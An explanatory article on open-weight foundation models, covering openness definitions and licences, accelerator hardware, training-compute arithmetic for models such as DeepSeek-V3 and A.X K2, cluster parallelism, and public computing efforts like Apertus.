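# Open foundation models and the computing hardware behind them: the trade-offs of releasing model weights

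## What open release means, and what the hardware does

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, such as answering questions, writing software or describing images. Training produces numbers called weights or parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Some developers put the weights online for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to these closed models through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). Open-weight models made up more than half of the foundation models offered commercially in 2025, according to *AI openness*, an article on the policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

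Downloaded model weights are of little use without hardware to run them. Large models need accelerators, expensive chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks in parallel. Access to these chips therefore strongly affects who can train a model and who benefits when a developer releases the weights.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. Each weight is a number used in that calculation. The weights start out random, so the model's predictions are useless before training. During training, software runs the model on text, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The final weights come from this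 process rather than being written by hand, and people can't read them the way a programmer reads a program.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a smaller scale. It starts from finished weights and continues training on perhaps a few thousand examples, such as medical reports or customer enquiries. Post-training is the wider term for all training after the first large run. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference means using the model to produce an answer from input text, one token at a time, while the weights stay fixed.

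Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's design can fine-tune the model and run inference on any machine large enough. A customer of a closed model can run inference and do whatever fine-tuning the developer chooses to sell, but every request passes through the developer's computers.

### What a developer can publish

Weights are only one part of a foundation model that a developer can release. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop convened by Mozilla and Columbia University, sorts the parts into datasets, code and weights. The datasets include the text for the first training run, the examples for fine-tuning and the test questions. The code includes programs for cleaning the data, training, evaluation and inference. A developer may release several versions of the weights, including checkpoints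 (copies saved partway through training) and compressed versions. Documentation and a licence go with all of these. The paper also distinguishes the model from the system around it. A public chatbot usually has hidden instructions, content filters and logging on top of the model, and a person who downloads the weights need not run any of these.

Most developers of "open" models publish only the final weights, enough code to run them and a technical report. Two organisations have tried to define what a fuller release should contain.

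The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024. To qualify, an AI system must let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms useful, developers must also release the "preferred form for making modifications": the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They may withhold data they cannot lawfully share if they describe it in full.

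LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI arm, instead grades releases. Its *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) lists 17 components and defines three classes. Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final parameters and a set of documents. Class II, "Open Tooling Model", adds the code for training, inference and evaluation. Class I, "Open Science Model", adds the datasets and intermediate checkpoints. Every class requires open licences for its components, with some latitude for the training data. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the specification, distinguishes completeness, which is how many of the parts a developer releases, from openness, which is how freely the licences let people use them.

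| Component | Typical open-weight release | Open Source AI Definition | Lowest framework class that requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Required | III |
| Inference code | Usually | Required | II |
| Training code | No | Required | II |
| Data-processing code | No | Required | I |
| Training data | No | Full description, plus whatever the developer may lawfully share | I |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | Optional | I |

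The definition requires data-processing code, which the framework requires only for its top class, Class I. Unlike Class I, however, the definition allows datasets to be missing. A model can therefore count as open source under the definition without qualifying for Class I.

Few well-known models meet the definition. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists five models that passed a trial review: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. Most of them came from non-profit or research groups. Llama 2 from Meta, Grok from Elon Musk's X, Phi-2 from Microsoft and Mixtral from the French company Mistral failed because of missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both. BLOOM, a large research model, would probably have passed with a different licence.

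### The dispute over "open source"

Journalists and companies often call any model with downloadable weights "open source". White and colleagues adopt the term "openwashing" for this. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that The New York Times had called a new Meta model open source when Meta's own chief executive had correctly called it open-weight. Marcus argues that with only the weights, a developer who suspects that Reddit posts make a model less safe cannot remove those posts and retrain it. Nor can a scientist check whether the training text included the answers to a benchmark, or how much of the model's output is recitation.

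OLMo, a model from the non-profit institute Ai2, comes with its training data and checkpoints. Researchers used them to run an experiment that would have been impossible with the weights alone. They inserted new facts into the training text and watched the model memorise and then forget them, as described in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026).

Other critics think the definition itself is too permissive. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) argued that training data is a neural network's source code because it programs the network, so a definition that permits secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative rejects the analogy. It argues that people who alter a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data, and that requiring every dataset would confine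 open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing patient records.

That reply is open to the opposite objection. If the test is the form in which people prefer to modify a model, and they mostly do so by fine-tuning the weights, then weights and inference code seem sufficient, as some programmers argue. Whether they are depends on the kind of change. A user can teach a model a company's terminology with only the weights, but removing a source from its training requires the data and the code. As Basdevant and colleagues point out, there seems to be no simple way to do that short of retraining the whole system, and few people outside the large developers have the chips to retrain it. Most users can therefore inspect published training data but can't rebuild the model from it, which is still useful but less than open source gives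 in ordinary software.

The definition has not settled the matter. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software, and Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK, were still critical of it a year after its release, according to the free software news site FOSS Force (2025). OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concluded that the AI definition had failed to gain support and that grading each component separately was probably better. OpenUK is a party to the argument, so its conclusion deserves somewhat less weight. But the Open Source Initiative has itself reopened the subject. In November, its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced a series of discussions on the definition's future. Meanwhile, usage has begun to shift towards "open-weight", which accurately describes what people receive.

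### Three licences

A licence determines what the recipient may lawfully do with the files, and licences vary widely. The MIT licence, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI attached to *GLM-5.2* (2026), is at the permissive end. It gives anyone free permission to use, copy, change, merge, publish and sell the model, provided they include the copyright notice and the permission notice in every substantial copy. It also disclaims all warranty and liability.

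OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a longer licence that grants much the same freedom as MIT. Those who pass the files on must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they have changed. Unlike MIT, which does not mention patents, Apache 2.0 expressly licenses any patents that the contributors hold on the work. A user who sues over patents in the work loses that patent licence. Apache 2.0 does not grant the right to use the developer's trademarks.

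The Beijing company Moonshot AI wrote its own terms for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights it released in July 2026. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository opens much like the MIT licence and then adds conditions. The most important concerns "Model as a Service", meaning a business that gives outsiders access to a language model, for instance through an API, with real control over the inputs or settings. If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and the group's total revenue, not just its income from hosting, exceeds $20 million over any twelve months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3, or anything derived from it, for any commercial purpose. A large cloud company with such a business would therefore need Moonshot's consent to build K3 into a shopping assistant, even if it never offered K3 through an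 API.

Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must also display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Purely internal use, such as a bank running K3 for its staff, is exempt from both conditions, as is use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners. The terms forbid no subject matter beyond what the law already forbids. They also do not stop users from training other models on K3's output, which White and colleagues found that some other licences restrict.

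So Moonshot gives the model away to nearly everyone except the companies best placed to compete with it in selling access. The newsletter Interconnected called the $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, observed that the previous model, K2, carried only the display rule. He also noted that seven providers offered K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of the release, most of them at Moonshot's own price, so the clause has not kept hosts away. However, K3 does not qualify as "open source", because some users must ask permission. For the same reason, it falls short even of the framework's Class III, which GLM-5.2 could reach with complete documentation. Moonshot does not claim otherwise and describes K3 as open-weight.

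A permissive licence does not by itself make a model open source. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative writes that half of the ten most-used models in a 2026 Mozilla report carry a licence it has approved, but cautions that this gives no information about their data or training code.

These licences may not fit model weights well. MIT and Apache 2.0 cover software, while weights are closer to data, and LF AI & Data recommends an open-data licence for them. In August 2026, Dolan submitted OpenMDW-1.1, a Linux Foundation licence for whole model releases, to the Open Source Initiative (*For Approval*, 2026). It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all. If courts decide that it does not, developers would have to enforce conditions like Moonshot's through contract, which may be hard against someone who got the files from a third party.

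### What an accelerator does

Training and inference consist almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. An ordinary processor, with a few dozen versatile cores, does this slowly. An accelerator is faster because it has thousands of simple arithmetic units working at once. Most accelerators are GPUs, chips first developed for computer graphics, and Nvidia is the leading supplier. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs.

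Four figures are enough to describe such a chip here. For Nvidia's B200, a common data-centre model, arithmetic speed is about 4.5 quadrillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on 8-bit numbers, and half that on 16-bit numbers. (Nvidia also quotes doubled figures, which hold only when a fixed share of the weights is zero.) The chip has about 180 gigabytes of memory. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which numbers move between memory and the arithmetic units, is about 8 terabytes per second. Its links to neighbouring chips, which let several chips share one model, carry 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions.

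Developers use two techniques to make large models fit this hardware. The first is the mixture of experts. A "dense" model uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, according to *GLM-5*, Zhipu's page for the model family. Each active weight requires roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a token takes about 80 billion FLOP. A dense model of the same size would need nearly 1.5 trillion. The hardware also reads fewer weights from memory for each token, but it needs just as much memory to hold the model, because the router may pick different experts for the next token and all 744 billion weights have to stay available.

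Quantisation reduces the memory a model takes up by storing each weight with fewer bits. Suppose a weight is 0.317 and the available values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1. Eight bits allow 256 values, and the nearest is 0.320. Four bits allow only 16, and the nearest is 0.375. Practical schemes space the values more cleverly, but using fewer bits still means larger rounding errors, and at some point the model's answers get worse. GLM-5.2 occupies 1,488 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight and 744 at 8 bits, and it would occupy 372 at 4 bits. Zhipu publishes both the 16-bit and the 8-bit version.

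Even the 8-bit version needs at least five B200s to hold the weights, and the files of Kimi K3 are about twice as large. Memory bandwidth matters as much as capacity. To produce one token for one user, the hardware must read the 40 gigabytes of active weights from memory, which takes 5 milliseconds at the bandwidth of a single B200. The arithmetic on those weights takes about 0.02 milliseconds. Because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle most of the time, operators process many users' requests together, so that each reading of the weights serves several of them. Unlike a company with thousands of customers, which can do this all day, a hobbyist with one conversation has no other requests to combine.

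### A release that nobody can recall

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own platform, and published the weights eleven days later. Any developer of a closed model can publish its weights at any time, but cannot withdraw them afterwards. Moonshot could delete the files from Hugging Face, the website that hosts them, but not the copies on other people's disks. It could write stricter terms for K3 than for K2, but the copies of K2 already in circulation keep the terms they came with. The developer of a closed model can correct a fault on its own servers and every customer gets the correction at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. White and colleagues list the inability to withdraw access or monitor use among the properties that distinguish open models from closed ones.

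This makes delay valuable, because a developer who waits forgoes the benefits of openness for some months but can still choose to release, whereas a release can't be undone and leaves the developer no way to cut off someone who misuses the model. But permanence is also much of the reason users want to download a model. The vendor of a closed model can raise its price, change its behaviour or retire it, and a customer who has built a product on it has to adapt. A hospital with a copy of the weights on its own machines can keep using the same model for as long as the machines last.

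The size of the largest models reduces the asymmetry a little. Few people own enough accelerators to run K3, so most users will access it through hosting companies, which can stop offering it.

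## What it takes to train a large model

A developer that publishes weights gives away the result of a computation that few organisations could carry out themselves. Its size depends mainly on two numbers, the model's active parameters and the number of tokens in its training text. A simple rule connects them:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

### Where the 6 comes from

For every token of training text, the software first runs the model forwards to get a prediction. As in inference, this takes 2 FLOP per active weight, the standard count that *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also uses. The software then works backwards from the last layer to the first. At each layer, it calculates how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which it needs to continue to the previous layer, and how the error would change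 if each weight changed, which it uses to adjust the weights. Each calculation is a multiplication of the same size as the forward one and takes another 2 FLOP per weight, bringing the total to 6. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, derives the figure in the same way.

Adjusting the weights takes a few more operations per weight, but the software does this once per batch (the tokens it processes between two adjustments) rather than once per token. A batch can contain tens of millions of tokens, so the extra computation is negligible. Experts that the router doesn't select for a token add no operations to the total for that token, because it isn't used to adjust their weights.

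The rule leaves out some of the work of attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. Those comparisons use no weights, and their number grows with the length of the text, so they add little computation for passages of a few thousand tokens but a great deal for passages of a million. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training, puts the true multiplier between 5 and 8 and uses 6 as its baseline.

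### From FLOP to chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model is old by now, but it is a good example because DeepSeek published the necessary figures. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

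DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for China to comply with American export controls. Pre-training, the first large run on general text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the run's total useful operations by that time gives an average of about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip.

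The H800's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and nominally twice that on 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the speed achieved divided by the peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, so its utilisation was about 17% measured against the 8-bit peak, or 35% against the 16-bit peak. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, use a lower 8-bit peak of 1,513 trillion, which would make it 23%. A utilisation figure is therefore hard to interpret without the peak used to calculate it. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training on these chips, so DeepSeek's result was fairly ordinary. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because some steps need more precise, slower arithmetic.

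The same calculation can be done for A.X K2, which SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, released in July 2026 as part of a government project to build national AI models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 33 billion active parameters, 8.2 trillion tokens of pre-training and about 70 days on 512 B200s. That works out at 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 520 trillion operations per second per chip, or 12% of the B200's 8-bit peak. The B200's peak speed is 2.3 times the H800's, but here it did only 1.5 times as much useful work per second.

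Part of the shortfall arises because the rule omits some of the computation. To save memory, SK Telecom discarded the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculated them during the backward pass. This added roughly 2 FLOP per weight, and including it raises utilisation to about 16%. The 70-day figure is also approximate and may include time when the chips were idle.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Chip time | Operations per second per chip |
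|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 31 million H100-hours | 340 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 million H800-hours | 340 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | – | – |
| A.X K2 (July 2026) | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 million B200-hours | 520 trillion |

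Training Meta's Llama 3.1 took more than eleven times as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3 on nearly the same amount of text, because Llama 3.1 is a dense model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), took about three times as much as V3 and a quarter as much as Llama 3.1. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 takes more computation per token to train than either DeepSeek model because it has 104 billion active parameters. Each trillion tokens takes 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice the figure for V4-Pro.

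Developers also use the rule in reverse. SK Telecom estimated how many FLOP its chips could deliver in the days available, then chose a model to fit. With a fixed number of FLOP, doubling the active parameters means halving the training text. The company had collected about 16 trillion tokens but had enough computation to train on only half of them, so it scored documents for educational value and difficulty and kept the best. In its own tests, A.X K2 beat its predecessor by more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks, even though the older model was trained on more text, about 10 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI similarly claims that Kimi K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of computation as Kimi K2's did. The number of FLOP used to train a model is therefore only a rough guide to how good it is.

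### What the $5.6 million left out

After pre-training, DeepSeek used 119,000 GPU-hours to teach V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. It multiplied the total, 2.788 million GPU-hours, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this sum covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, though many people took it for the cost of developing the model. The sum also excludes salaries. DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint during the run, so failures within it added little to the total, but any failed attempts beforehand belong to the excluded research. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the cost table leaves out that model's training.

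The rental price covers only the 54 days that pre-training occupied the cluster, but clusters are built to be used for longer. At $2 an hour per chip, keeping 2,048 chips for a full year would cost $36 million, whether or not they were in use.

Much of the rest of the year goes on experiments. Before a large run, a developer has to choose the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights. If it is too high, training can become unstable, and if it is too low, the model learns slowly and wastes the run. Trying several values at full size would be far too expensive, so developers train small models and extrapolate from the results. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the South Korean internet company Kakao did this for a model with 17 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Five small runs took 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. A conventional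 search, which also varies the size of the test models, would have added another 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The final run took about 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six, so the conventional search for a single setting would have used about 30% as much compute as the run itself, and Kakao's shorter search about 6%. Kim and colleagues give a figure of about 1% for the shorter search, which doesn't match the estimate from the rule.

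Denain and Wu tried to measure what share of the total went to such experiments. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now trading as Z.ai), disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train the models each company released over roughly the same period, converted them into dollars using ranges for utilisation and rental prices, and compared the result with the disclosed spending. They had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI.

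| Company | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If DeepSeek's spending was divided in a similar way, the computing behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million, before salaries. This is only an order-of-magnitude guess, because the percentages are uncertain and cover everything a company released in a year rather than one model. A single MiniMax video model, whose training might have cost from $5 million to $51 million, accounts for about 40% of that company's final-run total. Without it, the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs falls to about 12%. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers outside computing services but not its own hardware.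 Still, final runs took a minority of the money at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others. The $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to repeat V3's training using methods already known, but a poor estimate of what DeepSeek spent developing them.

### How a cluster divides the work

A single B200, working at the speed SK Telecom achieved, would need 98 years to train A.X K2, and it could not hold the model in memory. Training needs much more memory than inference because the software must store several numbers for each weight. SK Telecom's set-up stored a precise copy of the weight (4 bytes), the direction in which to adjust it (4 bytes), two running averages that smooth the adjustments (4 bytes together) and a working copy in 8 bits (1 byte). For 688 billion weights this comes to 8.9 terabytes, the memory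 of about 50 B200s, not counting intermediate results.

Developers therefore have to split both the data and the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*, list five ways of doing so, which most large runs combine:

- Data parallelism gives each copy of the model a different share of the batch.
- Pipeline parallelism puts successive groups of layers on different chips, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line.
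- Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips.
- Tensor parallelism divides individual tables of weights between chips.
- Sequence parallelism divides a long text between chips.

SK Telecom divided A.X K2's 61 layers into 16 groups and assigned two groups to each of eight pipeline stages, so every token passed through the stages twice. Within each stage, it spread each layer's 256 experts over the eight chips of one server, 32 to a chip. One full set of experts therefore took 64 chips, and the 512 chips held eight sets, each processing different text. The B200 has enough memory that SK Telecom did not need tensor parallelism.

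In each training step, the cluster divides a batch of 16,384 passages among the copies of the model. The chips of the first stage run the first of their two groups of layers and pass the results to the second stage, and so on to the eighth. The eighth stage sends its results back to the first, and the stages run their second groups in the same order. At nearly every layer, the cluster also sends each token to the chips that hold its eight chosen experts, and those chips send back their results. The backward pass then goes through the stages in reverse. Finally, the copies average their proposed adjustments so that they all change their weights identically.

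These steps put very different loads on the network. In the forward pass, a token moves between pipeline stages 15 times but is sent to experts 480 times (eight in each of 60 layers). SK Telecom therefore kept the expert traffic inside single servers, where links between chips are much faster than links between servers. Developers also try to reduce the time chips spend waiting for data by sending one set of results while the chips calculate the next. DeepSeek designed V3's training schedule around this overlap, which was especially important on H800s because Nvidia had slowed the links between those chips for the Chinese market.

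Expert parallelism also slows training when the router favours some experts, because the chips holding them get more work and all the others have to wait. DeepSeek handled this in V3 by adding a small correction to each expert's score. After every batch, it raised the correction by a fixed amount if the expert had received too few tokens and lowered it by the same amount if the expert had received too many. K3 has 896 experts per layer, and with so many, a fixed amount tends to be too large or too small. Moonshot instead uses one batch's scores to calculate the corrections that would have spread the tokens evenly, then applies them to the next batch, as *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains.

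### Failures, checkpoints and power

The chips in a training run depend on one another, so a single broken one usually stops the run. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 512 will have a failure every three or four days, and a cluster of 16,384 will have one about every 2.7 hours. To avoid starting over, the software regularly saves a checkpoint. For A.X K2, each checkpoint holds about 5.5 terabytes of weights and running averages.

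Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work repeated after each failure. A standard approximation puts the best interval at the square root of twice the writing time multiplied by the time between failures. If writing a checkpoint pauses training for one minute, the smaller cluster should save about every 100 minutes and loses about 2% of its time. The larger one should save about every 18 minutes and loses about 11%, not counting the time to replace the failed chip and restart. Large operators reduce these losses by writing checkpoints in the background and keeping spare machines ready.

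Some failures occur even when the hardware works. While training V4, DeepSeek ran into loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the prediction error. Returning to an earlier checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. Choosing the experts with a slightly older version of the weights made training more stable. This method slows training by about 20% while it is active, so the software switches it on only after a spike. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why the method works. Liu and colleagues describe a different kind of fault, in which the same model learned differently on two makes of chip. The model's predictions matched, but the adjustments to its weights did not. Before the main run began, the engineers found that the two software frameworks applied one routine correction to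 the weights inconsistently.

Supplying electricity is a modest problem at SK Telecom's scale. An eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so the 64 servers needed at most 0.9 megawatts, plus cooling. But 100,000 of these chips would need 175 megawatts before cooling, and an operator may wait years for a grid connection of that size.

### Where extra chips stop helping

Chips can share the work within a batch, so adding more can shorten each training step, but the steps must run one after another because each batch uses the weights adjusted after the previous one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's batches grew to 94.4 million tokens, and its training still took at least 350,000 steps.

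A.X K2's pipeline shows why adding chips speeds up training less and less. At 512 chips, each pipeline receives its share of the batch in 64 portions. The last of the eight stages has to wait for the other seven before it gets its first portion, so a pass takes 71 time slots under the simplest schedule. Each stage works for 64 of them and is idle for 10% of the time. If SK Telecom doubled the number of chips and kept the same batch, each pipeline would get only 32 portions and be idle for 18% of the time. With 4,096 chips, there would be eight portions and 47% idle time, so eight times as many chips would make training less than five times as fast. SK Telecom's schedule, with its two rounds, shortens the wait, but idle time still grows as chips are added. Traffic between chips also takes up a larger share of each step as the steps get shorter.

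A developer can fill the pipelines again by enlarging the batch, but each adjustment then uses more text without becoming proportionately better, so at some point the extra text is largely wasted. Kim and colleagues note that researchers disagree about where that point lies and how it moves as training goes on. Larger models also give the chips more to do at every step. This probably explains the nearly proportional speed-ups that Liu and colleagues, some of whom work for Huawei, report on thousands of Huawei's Ascend chips, including a run with 8,192 of them for a model of more than a trillion parameters. A big cluster is much more useful for training a big model than for finishing a small one quickly.

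### Who has the chips, and how fast the cost grows

The largest clusters belong to American technology companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Many developers rent computing from those that run cloud businesses, or from smaller providers. MiniMax rents all of its research computing, according to Denain and Wu, and Z.ai appears to rent most of it, but DeepSeek describes the 2,048 H800s as its own cluster. Even successful developers run short of computing capacity. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions for this reason after launching K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Organisations without a cluster can try to pool machines or apply to use public ones.

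Public figures suggest that the computation used in the largest training runs roughly tripled every year from 2020 to 2024. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and Llama 3.1 took 120 times as much four years later. Cost rose more slowly, because chips delivered more FLOP per dollar. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1's 31 million GPU-hours would cost $62 million. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 at about $500 million in total.

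The later trend is harder to follow because developers of closed models rarely publish parameter and token counts any more. This also makes it difficult for outsiders to check legal thresholds based on training FLOP. Among open developers, DeepSeek roughly tripled its training computation between V3 and V4-Pro, while SK Telecom used about a fifth less for A.X K2 than for its previous model. K3 would have needed about 60 trillion tokens to match Llama 3.1's training computation, more than most open developers report using. The gap in computation between an ordinary open-weight run and the largest closed ones may well have widened since 2024, even as open models got much better.

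### The growing share of post-training

DeepSeek spent 5,000 GPU-hours on V3's post-training, 0.2% of the total. Developers have since moved much more of their effort to this stage. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and using software tools, first on good examples and then with reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them, using answers that the single model had generated. Moonshot did something similar for K3, with nine specialist models covering three areas at three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot trained these models on tasks in sandboxes, which are small isolated computers where a model can run programs without doing damage. It created 51.2 million sandboxes during training and testing.

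Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. The model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, which adds 2 FLOP per active weight per token to the usual 6. The larger problem is that generation, like other inference, often leaves the arithmetic units idle while data arrives from memory. Long tasks in a sandbox add further delays. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for this stage in their main text, and even less in their appendix. The same number of FLOP can therefore cost several times as much as in pre-training. The rule of six omits both generation and idle time, so it estimates a model's cost less accurately as this stage grows.

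A developer can produce a new version of an existing model by paying only for post-training, without repeating pre-training. Z.ai said that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training on an unchanged base model, the model produced by pre-training.

Moonshot's K3 report argues that open developers have pushed post-training hard while most of their base models have stayed at around a trillion parameters. It says that applying similar methods to similar bases will produce similar results and leave the best closed models further ahead. Moonshot is partly defending its decision to build a much larger base. But even if open developers do need larger bases, only one developer has to pay for each. A company that downloads the weights skips pre-training and pays only for the changes it wants to make.

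## Training without owning a large cluster

A university, small company or small country can apply for time on a public supercomputer, rely on a non-profit that has raised money for chips, pool machines over the internet, or start from weights someone else has released.

### Apertus and the Swiss national supercomputer

Apertus is a pair of language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from the Swiss AI Initiative. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL run the initiative with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), whose Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each GH200 combines an H100-generation accelerator with an ordinary processor. Training the larger model, which is dense, on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). That is twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 and a little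 under a fifth of that used for Llama 3.1.

The main run used between 2,048 and 4,096 chips and about 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. These figures leave out failures, downtime and a slow start. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat on a well-prepared system would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours with overheads, and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That is 38% of one of the world's ten highest-ranked supercomputers for three months. Centres usually share such machines among climate modellers, physicists and many other groups, and few would give one project that large a share for that long.

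The engineers also had to adapt a machine built mainly for scientific simulation. Early runs were erratic because file storage was slow and Nvidia's driver had a bug. A fault in Linux also crashed whole servers. CSCS moved the training data to flash storage, patched Linux and kept spare servers ready. It also raised the job time limit to 48 hours, with each job queuing the next one. In scaling tests that began with 32 chips, efficiency was still 80% at 4,096.

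The initiative published the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code, tests and the scripts that rebuild the training text, all under permissive licences. That text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The developers left out web pages whose owners had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, even if an older crawl had collected them. They also excluded some tokens from the prediction error during training, which makes it hard for the model to memorise passages word for word. These choices reduce the legal risk for public bodies, but they also exclude text that a less careful developer might use.

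The canton of Ticino now translates sensitive government documents with Apertus on its own systems, and a Basel news outlet uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts, as CSCS (2026) reports. The models passed four million downloads in their first year, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

### Public computing in the United States and Europe

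The American counterpart, the National AI Research Resource, is a programme led by the National Science Foundation (NSF) that gives researchers time on computers belonging to universities, federal laboratories and companies. In September 2026, the NSF announced an operations centre for the programme, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run together (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). A month earlier, the NSF had launched a $100 million programme for regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

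If the ten hubs shared the money equally and spent all of it renting GPUs at $2 an hour, each would get 5 million GPU-hours, less than one training run of the larger Apertus model used. The programme's total funding is 2% of what Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The funding is enough for many groups to study and adapt models or train small ones, but not for any of them to train a large one.

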